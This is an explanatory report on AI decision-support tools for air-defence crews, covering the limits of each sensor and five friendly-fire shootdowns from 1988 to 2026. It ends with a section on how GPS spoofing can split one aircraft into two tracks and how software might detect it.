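# AI decision support for military operators facing information overload and spoofed or conflicting sensor data

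## What must an air-defence crew decide, and from what information?

Air-defence crews detect approaching aircraft, missiles and drones, work out whose they are, and shoot down the hostile ones. They work in the combat information centres of warships, in the control shelters of land-based missile batteries, and aboard fighters and radar aircraft. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment observed in *Who Goes There* (1993) that modern ordnance almost always goes where the crew points it. Most friendly fire (a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces) happens because the crew aimed at the wrong target.

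Armed forces and companies are building software, much of it labelled artificial intelligence, for the work that comes before crews aim a weapon. The software compares reports from several sensors, flags signals that may be false and ranks approaching objects by the danger they pose. It is decision support as long as it informs or advises a person who still makes the decision.

### One contact, from first echo to missile

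A ship's computers link successive radar echoes from an object into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, course and assigned identity. The air picture is all the tracks that the crew can see at one time.

The crew must then decide whether the object is friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown, a step called combat identification. They narrow it down by working out whether it is a flock of birds or an aircraft, a missile or a fighter, and, if it is a fighter, which type it is and which air force it belongs to. The air force can be the hardest to determine. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France, which was fighting on the American side.

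After an aircraft is identified as hostile, an officer must still decide whether to fire. The aircraft may be out of range, or a closer threat may matter more. If the officer decides to fire, the crew picks a weapon, launches it, checks the result and may have to fire again. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a master's project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, splits this sequence into 17 decisions. It rates two of them as high-risk to hand to a machine: checking that no friendly forces are within reach of the weapon, and choosing how to attack.

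Several people share these decisions. In a US cruiser's combat information centre, some operators label tracks and send identification queries, while others run the data links, talk to friendly aircraft or prepare the missiles. A tactical action officer directs the fight and can order a launch if the captain has delegated that authority. A Patriot missile battery's control shelter has a far smaller crew, normally a tactical control officer, an assistant at a second console and a communications operator. A battalion command post above them coordinates several batteries. In a carrier strike group, one ship commands air defence for all the others. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had that job in December 2024 when it shot down a US Navy jet on its captain's decision, as TWZ reported in *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

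The crew also relies on rules of engagement, the orders that govern when it may fire. Most importantly, these rules set what the crew should presume about an unknown aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasted the defence of a carrier with the defence of a wide area. A carrier is a single, very valuable target, and one attacker that gets through can disable it, so in wartime its defenders treat an approaching aircraft as hostile until it proves otherwise. Crews defending a wide area have other layers of defence behind them, so a missed enemy does less harm, and they presume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly until they have positive evidence that it is hostile.

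Fear also makes a crew more likely to presume that an aircraft is hostile. A crew that feels safe will wait until it is nearly certain before shooting, but may need convincing not to shoot if it expects to be hit within seconds. In training exercises, air-defence gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, although nobody had taught them to.

### What each source can and cannot tell

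**Radar** sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. The delay gives distance, the antenna's direction gives bearing, and a shift in the echo's frequency gives speed towards or away from the ship. None of this reveals ownership or intent. Some systems can estimate an aircraft's type from fine detail in its echo, but they need stored data on dozens of aircraft from every angle and with different weapon loads. An enemy may also fly the same type as friendly forces.

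**IFF** (identification friend or foe) equipment sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy, because the aircraft may be an airliner without the military code or a friend with a broken transponder or an outdated key, or the interrogating equipment may be faulty. The Office of Technology Assessment called such systems "really just friend identifiers". Because IFF can never confirm that an aircraft is hostile, a crew needs other evidence to reclassify it from "unknown" to "hostile".

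The encryption matters because an enemy who could forge the reply could fly through the defences as a friend. Even without breaking the code, an enemy could record a valid exchange and replay it, so the keys have to change often. But some US Army air-defence units in Europe complained that handling the keys was so onerous that it stifled their training with the system.

**Link 16** is a military data network over which ships, aircraft and ground units share positions and tracks. It shows a crew tracks beyond the reach of its own radar and friendly aircraft that identify themselves. But it shows only those who take part, and one ship's mislabelled track can spread to everyone else's screen. Gaps are also hard to notice, because a friendly aircraft that has dropped off the network looks much like an unidentified one. Link 16 was down for about three hours in the evening before the Gettysburg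 shootdown, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and the two returning jets that the cruiser later targeted were labelled "unknown".

**ADS-B** is an open broadcast in which an aircraft transmits its own identity and position, typically about twice a second. Airliners use it for air traffic control, and a military crew can use it to match a radar track with a civil flight. The standard broadcast includes no proof that it is true, and anyone with suitable radio equipment can transmit a false one, so a crew should check ADS-B messages against radar. Military aircraft often switch their broadcasts off, so a missing broadcast does not establish what an aircraft is.

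A crew relies on **GPS** to know where its own ship or launcher is, and friendly aircraft rely on it to report their positions. It does not directly measure anything about the contact on the screen. A receiver works out its own position and the exact time by comparing signals from at least four satellites. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so they are easy to jam (drown out with noise). Spoofing, in which a receiver accepts a false signal as genuine, is worse in one respect because it raises no alarm. Dan Moran, a vice president at the equipment maker Cubic Defense, wrote in Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (2026) that adversaries now do both in combat, and that this also disrupts network timing.

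Counting how many sources agree can mislead both operators and software, because the sources may not be independent. An aircraft's ADS-B position normally comes from GPS, and its Link 16 position often depends on GPS too. If the two match, they may both reflect a single GPS measurement. A radar echo from the same position is a separate measurement, so it is stronger evidence than a second GPS-based report.

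### How much time there is

The Earth's curve hides low-flying objects from a radar at sea level. The distance at which a target rises above the horizon is roughly

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height),

with both heights in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. For a ship's radar 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 92 seconds.

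If the crew wants to destroy the missile 10 km away with an interceptor that averages 1,000 m/s, it has about 49 of the 92 seconds for everything before launch. The interceptor takes 10 seconds to get there, during which the missile flies another 3 km, so the crew must launch when the missile is 13 km out. The crew has the full 49 seconds only if the radar picks up the missile the moment it clears the horizon. Moran's figure for a low-flying cruise missile, 60 to 90 seconds from detection to intercept, is in the same range.

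Height buys time. A radar aircraft at 7,500 m could detect the same missile from about 366 km, some 20 minutes before it arrived. (On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, TWZ reported, the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.)

Very fast weapons shorten the time available for decisions even when they fly high. Jones and colleagues divided published detection ranges by published missile speeds and picked three cases: 58.65 minutes for a Chinese WZ-8 drone detected by a long-range early-warning radar, 9.72 minutes for a DF-21D missile, and 1.51 minutes for a DF-17 hypersonic missile that a Navy ship detects at 310 km. The shortest case allows a little over five seconds for each of their 17 decisions.

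### Advice, automatic fire, and what "AI" covers

The same software can often advise a crew or replace it. In late September 2026 the Dutch company Intelic tested a system whose software combined data from several radars, sensors and cameras to pick out a simulated hostile drone. A reconnaissance drone confirmed the target by image recognition. The system served as decision support in this test because a person then decided to launch the interceptor. The company's founder said the whole process could run without a person, according to LB.ua's *Нідерландська Intelic випробувала ШІ-систему перехоплення дронів і впроваджує її в Україні* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that relays Reuters.

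Engineers often describe the range in between with a ten-level scale that the psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, and Jones and colleagues used it for their 17 decisions. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person. One system can use different levels for different tasks, such as level 10 for updating a track and level 3 for choosing an attack. Level 6 is awkward because a person is nominally in charge, but if the veto window is four seconds long, failing to respond in that time counts as consent.

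NATO describes its own AI experiments as advisory. According to the IBTimes UK article *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*, it told reporters that AI may sift sensor data and suggest options while people keep authority over engagements. One aim is to cut the delay between information and decision by more than half.

"AI" also covers two different kinds of program. In an expert system, people write the rules. A rule might raise the probability that a track is civilian if it follows an airway at a steady height and answers air traffic control. Anyone can read the rule afterwards and dispute it, but it covers only what its writers thought of. A learned model extracts patterns from examples, such as thousands of recorded tracks or images of drones. It can pick up patterns that no expert wrote down, but it can also fail without warning on something unlike its training data. In 2020, Jones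 and colleagues mostly proposed expert systems for the near term and put systems that keep refining their own decisions by machine learning ten or more years ahead. The image recognition in Intelic's test almost certainly came from a learned model, so learned models were being tested sooner than that, at least on this narrower task.

### The argument for AI support

The argument for giving crews these tools comes down to four premises:

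1. Crews have more data than they can check in the time available.
2. Errors often occur although the correcting evidence was available.
3. Software can cross-check that evidence faster than people can.
4. Crews who receive the result make better decisions.

Jones and colleagues give the fullest account of crews overwhelmed by shorter decision cycles, more data and more systems to manage, with some of the sensor data incomplete or wrong. Their account is very plausible given the arithmetic above, but they assumed the overload and did not measure it.

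The idea that crews often have access to the information that would correct their mistake has better support. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that most friendly fire could have been avoided if the right information had reached the shooter at any one step before the shot. Navy investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group around the Gettysburg "possessed sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. But the investigators also blamed thin training and poor communication between commanders, which could reasonably justify adding joint exercises before adding software.

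Software can also compare only the data it receives. In a case from outside air defence, a US intelligence analyst noted changes in 2019 at a site in Minab, Iran, that the military had listed as a naval facility but that had become a school. The analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders who struck the building, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An automated cross-check might have caught the error, but only if somebody had first connected the two systems.

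The evidence on speed is weaker than it first looks. Jones and colleagues simulated their three cases. Against the DF-21D, they first automated each decision only as far as its risk seemed to allow, and the defence ran out of time in all 1,000 runs. They then raised the level of automation for six decisions, including the check for nearby friendly forces, and the defence finished in time in every run. Against the DF-17, full automation succeeded in 835 of 1,000 runs. However, they got the figure of 3.45 minutes for each human decision by dividing the longest scenario by 17, not by timing a real crew. The simulation also contained a single threat and assumed that every detection and every shot succeeded. It counted a run as a success if the defence finished before the missile arrived, so it could not record a fast shot at an airliner as a failure.

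Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the US Air Force's battle-management team, said that in a 2025 experiment two vendors' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour, and that machines made recommendations 16 times faster (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*). Those solutions were plans for responding to a threat, which is a different task from deciding whether the threat is an enemy.

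Critics object most to the premise that faster answers make for better decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a warning at a Washington hearing in September 2026 that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate its results. The warning concerned military targeting in general, but it applies more strongly to a crew with 49 seconds. Jones and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that operators stop using an aid that raises too many false alarms and rely too heavily on one they trust. Such over-reliance is close to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A faster aid could lead a crew with this bias to fire sooner on a wrong answer.

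## Why have crews fired on friendly and civilian aircraft?

Real shootdowns can test the premise that crews often err while evidence that would correct them is available. Investigators can replay the recorded radar data and question the crew, so they can often work out what each person could have known before the crew fired. Five incidents between 1988 and 2026 are especially useful. They killed 469 people, nearly all aboard two airliners.

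One crew accepted a false label from its own software, another misread correct data on its consoles, and a third did not know that part of its equipment had failed. A tool that would have prevented one of these mistakes could have made another more likely.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the US-led invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and on 2 April Patriot fire destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. In another incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied all three incidents. Its full report is secret, but it published a summary.

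Neither Patriot crew was assigned to shoot at aircraft. Their batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The crews shot down one aircraft that had been classified as an anti-radiation missile and another that had been classified as a ballistic missile. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, found that the Tornado was the aircraft classified as an anti-radiation missile.

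According to the British inquiry, Patriot's software classified each track by comparing its flight path and speed with stored criteria for different kinds of missile. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world and were so broad that a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. The lack of a reply was consistent with the missile label, since a missile has no transponder. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course.

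The Defense Science Board looked beyond the individual crews and found three shortfalls. The first was that Mode IV, the encrypted IFF mode, performed very poorly. It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had permanently fixed it. With about 60 Patriot units on the ground and 41,000 coalition flights, the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen somewhere.

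Patriot crews also knew little of what other units could see. The task force found that Patriot batteries, AWACS radar aircraft and Aegis warships lacked the links and software to routinely exchange data and match up their tracks, although people tend to assume they do this. It described a Patriot battery on the battlefield as "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak.

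The last shortfall was that the system ran largely automatically and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to question each label. But in 30 days of war, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles amid those 41,000 coalition flights. The task force put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1, though these figures give about 4,600 to 1. When friendly objects outnumber enemy ones so heavily, even a small error rate can produce as many false alarms as correct ones.

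The same automation did well against ballistic missiles, its intended targets. Patriot crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. The task force counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. A crew that stopped to question every label might have let a missile through. The task force still recommended giving operators more control over the system, with new software, displays and training to support this, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. It expected future wars to be harder because Patriot crews would have to deal with missiles and aircraft at the same time.

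The task force also cautioned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. The three shortfalls it identified are therefore better read as conditions that made such mistakes likely than as proven causes of each one.

A cross-checking tool in the battery's shelter would have had little data to check. It could have compared the Patriot's own radar track with the silent transponder, but both fitted the false label. It would have been much more useful with a data link to a radar aircraft that had tracked the Tornado's return flight, or with a list of the routes assigned to returning aircraft. Even without a link, it could have shown the crew how loose the criteria were, which might have persuaded them to wait a little longer. But a tool that based a second confident recommendation on the same radar track would only have repeated the error.

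### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them, and fired only about seven minutes after it took off from Bandar Abbas.

The ship's own equipment had the right data. A Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty examined recordings from the cruiser's Aegis combat system, the computers that connect its radar, displays and missiles. They showed an aircraft that climbed steadily along a civil airway and answered IFF queries with a civilian code. However, crew members called out that it was descending and speeding up, and the captain relied on their reports.

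Fogarty's team traced the F-14 label to a small error with the IFF equipment. An operator had pointed it at the area around Bandar Abbas, which was both a fighter base and a civil airport, and he did not move it as the airliner flew on. He then received a military code, probably from a fighter on the ground, and attached it to the airliner. Another sailor searched the airline timetable but failed to find the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. One officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged the call.

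Software could have caught the IFF slip quite easily. The delay of an IFF reply, like that of a radar echo, gives the distance to the transponder that sent it. The military reply came from far behind the airliner, so a program that compared the IFF and radar distances could have warned that they belonged to different aircraft. The mistake about altitude could have been caught with an even simpler aid. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from changing digits on a small display. An arrow next to the track for "climbing" or "descending" would have contradicted what the crew were telling each other.

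The crew might not have heeded a warning. The inquiry concluded that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had probably led them to distort the data without noticing. People who can read rising numbers as falling ones may also explain away an alert. The crew also had reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Stark's crew had not fired in defence.

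### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The crew of USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, also fired despite evidence against doing so. In this case, much of the equipment had also failed.

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. The carrier's jets had just struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected. At 23:25 UTC on 21 December 2024, the cruiser began firing at returning American jets that its crew had mistaken for cruise missiles. It launched two missiles within about a minute, according to Air Force Times. One destroyed an F/A-18 just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second F/A-18 and exploded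 in the sea. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Link 16 had performed badly for weeks before that evening's outage. The IFF faults were worse and more varied. Navy investigators quoted by TWZ listed out-of-date replies that stayed on the screen, replies in the current encrypted mode that did not appear, and replies that the system failed to match with tracks from a network that pools radar data. Many of the crew had run into these faults during the deployment, but nobody had properly reported them up the chain of command, and the people on duty during the shootdown did not know that the IFF system was not working. They attributed the missing replies to the jets rather than to a fault on their own ship.

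The crew had also reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before they fired. They may therefore have had very short track histories for the jets, and less chance to notice where the jets had come from.

Observers on the cruiser thought that all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. This belief implied that anything still flying towards the carrier was hostile, so a missing identification looked like proof of an enemy.

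Poor coordination over many hours led to the mistake. The cruiser had not taken part in planning the strike, and the air-defence briefing for that night did not reach every unit. Commanders later reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles, which surprised the cruiser's captain so much that he called his superiors to voice concern. As the jets came back, some messages went unacknowledged, and the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information.

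The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing, although people elsewhere in the strike group could see that something was wrong. At 23:25 the group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on an object that others had identified as a cruise missile. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The delay left other returning aircraft at risk, though it did not cause the two launches, which were over within about a minute.

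The investigators held the cruiser's captain responsible. They judged his decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, but added that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists the causes as too little joint training, too few challenges to the captain from his crew, and poor cohesion across the strike group, and omits the equipment faults.

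The point about training has good support, because the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. But the equipment clearly mattered too. Navy officers told reporters, including TWZ, that the IFF fault affected ships well beyond the cruisers, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on fixing deficiencies in the Aegis system. The Navy is unlikely to have spent that much if it thought training alone was to blame.

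Software might have helped the crew with three fairly simple checks. It could have sent IFF queries to jets that had just taken off from the carrier, whose identity was certain, and warned of a fault in the ship's own equipment if no replies appeared. It could have compared the number of jets launched with the number landed. It could also have alerted the crew when another screen in the strike group showed a friend where the cruiser's showed a missile, although this might have come too late to prevent the cruiser's first shot. The second and third checks need data from other ships, sent over networks that had been failing. The software would have been safe to use only if it had shown the crew which of its data were old or missing.

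A badly designed tool could have made the crew more certain of their mistake. Its inputs would have shown an object with no IFF reply and no Link 16 identity, heading for the carrier during a cruise-missile attack. If the software assumed its sources were working, it would probably have rated the jet a likely missile and ranked it near the top of the threat list.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

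On 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq, and its air defences were waiting for the Americans to strike back.

According to the 2021 final report by Iran's civil accident investigators, the crew of a mobile missile launcher had moved it that night and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran, but on the crew's display it seemed to be approaching the city from the south-west. The operator mistook it for a cruise missile. He tried to report it to his command centre, could not get through, and fired without the approval he needed.

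Much of this account relies on Iran's own statements. A Canadian forensic team, set up because many of the victims were citizens or residents of Canada, found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown. But it criticised the Iranian authorities for offering little proof of their account and for leaving the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected an attack.

If the account is right, software could have exposed the misalignment before the airliner took off. A launcher that is wrongly aligned still measures distance correctly and shifts every bearing by the same angle. For any airliner in view that broadcasts its position over ADS-B,

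bearing on the launcher's radar − bearing calculated from ADS-B ≈ 107°.

A single mismatch might come from a false broadcast, but the same mismatch for several airliners at once would suggest that the launcher's bearings were wrong. Checking for this requires only an ADS-B receiver and a program that compares its data with the radar's, not a learned model. Without the receiver, a tool would have done harm by treating the wrong bearings as correct and calculating a precise path for a nonexistent missile.

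Closing Iran's airspace for the night would have been a better remedy than any software, because the crew would have had no airliner to misidentify.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

The most recent incident is also the least understood. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, confirmed in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March (04:03 UTC on 2 March). All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM said the incident happened during active combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and that an investigation was under way.

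Press reports indicate that a fighter fired the missiles, although the phrase "air defences" suggests a launch from the ground. A US official told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the jets, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026). Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Pictures on social media appear to show an F-15E that had lost both tail fins to a hit from behind, which fits these accounts. CENTCOM declined to comment on the reports.

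Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, described an Iranian account of the incident, given in a state television interview by three men who said they had bombed a US Army camp in Kuwait. They claimed to have flown two F-5 jets below 50 feet in radio silence, and to have caused so much confusion that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es. A raid would be consistent with CENTCOM's mention of attacks by Iranian aircraft. But the men had an obvious interest in taking credit, and they could hardly have known why a Kuwaiti pilot decided to fire. Binnie also noted that the report of a single F/A-18 remained uncorroborated.

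The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait the day before. The drone had gone undetected, according to an Army report described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Fear of another attack may have made the Kuwaitis quicker to see a threat, as it did with the gunners in training exercises, but no official finding supports this so far.

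More than six months later, the public still lacked a full explanation. Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* on 24 September that the information released by then did not fully account for the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still cited only CENTCOM's statement for the three jets.

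Whether software could have helped depends partly on whether the F-15Es had their transponders on, which is not known. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes back, identify the other aircraft by eye. If the transponders were on and the Kuwaiti pilot skipped the query, equipment that sent it automatically and displayed the answer might have prevented the shootdown. If the transponders were off, the same equipment would have shown only another missing reply.

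The former pilot also inferred that the missiles were probably small heat-seekers fired from behind, because all six crew members survived. If so, the range was fairly short, and the Kuwaiti pilot may have been close enough to see the jets. A better air picture on the ground would then have helped only if somebody had passed it to the cockpit in time.

### Too much trust, or too little attention

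The incidents differ most in where the correct evidence was when the crew fired.

| Incident | What the crew took the aircraft for | Evidence against this | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An attacking F-14 | Steady climb, civilian code, civil airway | On the ship's own consoles |
| Patriot, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile; a ballistic missile | Coalition flight plans and other units' tracks | Outside the battery, over weak or missing links |
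| Flight 752, 2020 | A cruise missile | ADS-B broadcast, normal departure from Tehran | In civil air traffic data |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Friendly symbols, jets still due to land | Partly on other screens in the strike group |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The Patriot and Vincennes cases call for opposite remedies. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a false label from the software, and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. On the Vincennes, the computers had the right altitude and civilian code, but the crew got both wrong. The Vincennes crew might have held their fire if the Navy had told them to trust the computers more, but the same advice would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew already trusted their system. The Gettysburg's crew made both kinds of mistake. They trusted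 a broken IFF system and missed signs elsewhere in the strike group that the jets were friendly.

General advice about how far to trust a machine is not much use to a crew. A tool can help more by showing which sources support a label, whether those sources are independent, and whether they are working. On the Vincennes, this would have shown that a military code had not come from the aircraft's location. On the Gettysburg, it would have replaced "no IFF reply" with "IFF equipment may be faulty", giving the crew a very different basis for deciding whether to fire.

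In three of the incidents, the crew mistook an aircraft with people aboard for a missile. Nobody expects a missile to answer an IFF query or a radio call, so once a crew or its software has classified an object as a missile, the usual checks for a friend become less useful. A missile also leaves the crew less time to think. A cross-checking tool should therefore test whether the object could be an aircraft before treating a lack of reply as normal.

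Information overload describes only some of these cases. It fits the Vincennes crew, who were in a gun battle, in a noisy control room, with more data than they could absorb. But the Patriot crew in the Tornado case and the Iranian missile crew had too little information and were cut off from people who knew better. Software that sorts and ranks data would not have supplied what they lacked. A working connection to those people would have been the most valuable improvement. The premise that correcting evidence is often available holds up, but that evidence was often available to someone other than the crew that fired.

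Judging tools by these cases also introduces a bias, because investigators look hardest at shots that turned out to be wrong. They rarely review cases where a crew fired on equally thin evidence and destroyed a real missile. The five incidents can show which mistakes a tool might have caught, but not how often the same tool would have led a crew to hold fire against a real attack. The attacks on the Stark and Port Shuaiba show the harm that error can do.

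These crews all made their mistakes without being deceived by an enemy. In the four cases with published official findings, investigators blamed faulty or misaligned equipment, missing connections and human error. An opponent deliberately sending false signals would add to all of these problems.

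## How does GPS spoofing mislead a crew, and how can software detect it?

GPS spoofing can put a false position on a crew's screen even when everyone reporting to them is honest. A friendly pilot passes on the position the jet's spoofed receiver calculated, and the crew has to work out why their radar shows the jet somewhere else.

### Why a receiver can accept a false signal

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its own position and the time at which it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the signal's delay by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so every measurement contains the same unknown error:

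measured distance = true distance + speed of light × receiver's clock error

A GPS receiver must solve for four unknowns (three coordinates and its clock error), so it needs signals from four satellites. It calculates the position and time that best fit the signals it is tracking, but this calculation can't establish whether they came from space. The basic civil signal follows a published format and carries no proof of origin, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate it. If the false signals are consistent with one another, the receiver calculates a wrong position, a wrong time or both, and reports no fault. Many receivers use extra satellites to find and reject a single inconsistent signal, but this doesn't help against a full set of consistent false signals.

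Aviation Week's *Spoofing* notes that jamming is easier to detect than spoofing because the receiver loses its position and the navigation display normally shows a failure. An air-defence crew sees a jammed friendly aircraft's position reports stop or become visibly poor, whereas a spoofed aircraft keeps sending reports that look normal.

### What military signals and antennas resist

GPS satellites also broadcast encrypted signals for military users. A transmitter without the key cannot create a valid one, so military receivers are much harder to spoof. However, an opponent can still rebroadcast a genuine signal without decoding it, a weakness similar to the one in IFF. Encryption also does little against jamming, since strong enough noise drowns out encrypted signals too.

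Antennas with several elements help with both problems. The satellites are spread across the sky, while a hostile transmitter usually sits in one place near the horizon. The antenna can combine the signals from its elements so that whatever arrives from a chosen direction cancels out. In principle, an antenna with seven elements can cancel signals from six directions, but it can't cope with more sources than that. It may also lose a satellite that lies in one of those directions.

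Many of the aircraft and ships on a crew's screen have neither protection. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said in *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) that no aircraft flying today has a built-in receiver that can use anything but the original civil GPS signal. (GNSS is the general term for GPS and similar satellite systems.) He presumably meant civil aircraft, which are the ones a crew most needs to recognise and spare.

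### How one aircraft becomes two tracks

To decide whether a reported position and a radar echo belong to the same aircraft, sensor-fusion software relies largely on how close together they are. Suppose it accepts matches only within 2 km, and spoofing has shifted a returning jet's GPS position by 8 km. The jet reports the shifted position over Link 16, so a friendly symbol appears over empty sea, while the jet's radar echo, 8 km away, has no label. The crew sees two aircraft, one of them unidentified and heading for the ship.

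A working IFF system can resolve this because it measures the jet's distance without GPS, so the jet's reply should match the radar echo rather than the false position. If IFF is also failing, as it was on the Gettysburg, the crew has little left to connect the echo with the friendly report.

The software may also make the reverse mistake and attach the friendly label to an enemy aircraft that happens to fly close to the false position, much as the operator on the Vincennes attached a fighter's code to an airliner.

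If the ship's own receiver is spoofed, the radar still measures distance and bearing correctly, but the software plots every track from the wrong position for the ship. All the ship's tracks are therefore displaced by the same amount from those other units report. Software can look for this shared displacement, much as it could have looked for the shared bearing error of the misaligned launcher in the flight 752 case.

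GPS also supplies time. According to the Texas laboratory, ships use it to synchronise their clocks and radar equipment. A defence network timestamps its reports so that software can work out where each aircraft is now. If a clock is wrong by one second, the software misplaces an aircraft flying at 250 m/s by 250 m. A larger error may lead the software to discard the reports as out of date, and encrypted systems whose codes change with the time of day may stop recognising one another.

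False positions also spread beyond the receivers that pick up the false signal. Merchant ships broadcast their positions over AIS, the maritime counterpart of ADS-B. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes how spoofed ships rebroadcast their wrong positions, which then appeared on other ships' charts. Humphreys called the result "just chaos on your electronic chart display". ADS-B can spread a spoofed aircraft's position in the same way. (Somebody can also fabricate an ADS-B message outright, which is a separate problem.)

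### How common interference has become

Six countries in the Baltic region told the International Civil Aviation Organization that Russian jamming and spoofing had disrupted 122,600 flights in the first four months of 2025, according to *Thousands of flights in Europe affected by Russian GPS jamming* (Volokita, 2025). In April, the interference affected 27.4% of flights in the region, and more than 42% in some areas. *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (GPS World, 2025) reports that the six countries traced the interference to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov.

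Sweden's Transport Agency received 733 reports of interference from January to August 2025, compared with 495 in all of 2024 and 55 in 2023, Polskie Radio reported. Finland's communications agency, Traficom, recorded more interference in spring 2026, especially in March, and also detected spoofing. According to its *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland*, part of the increase came from better monitoring equipment.

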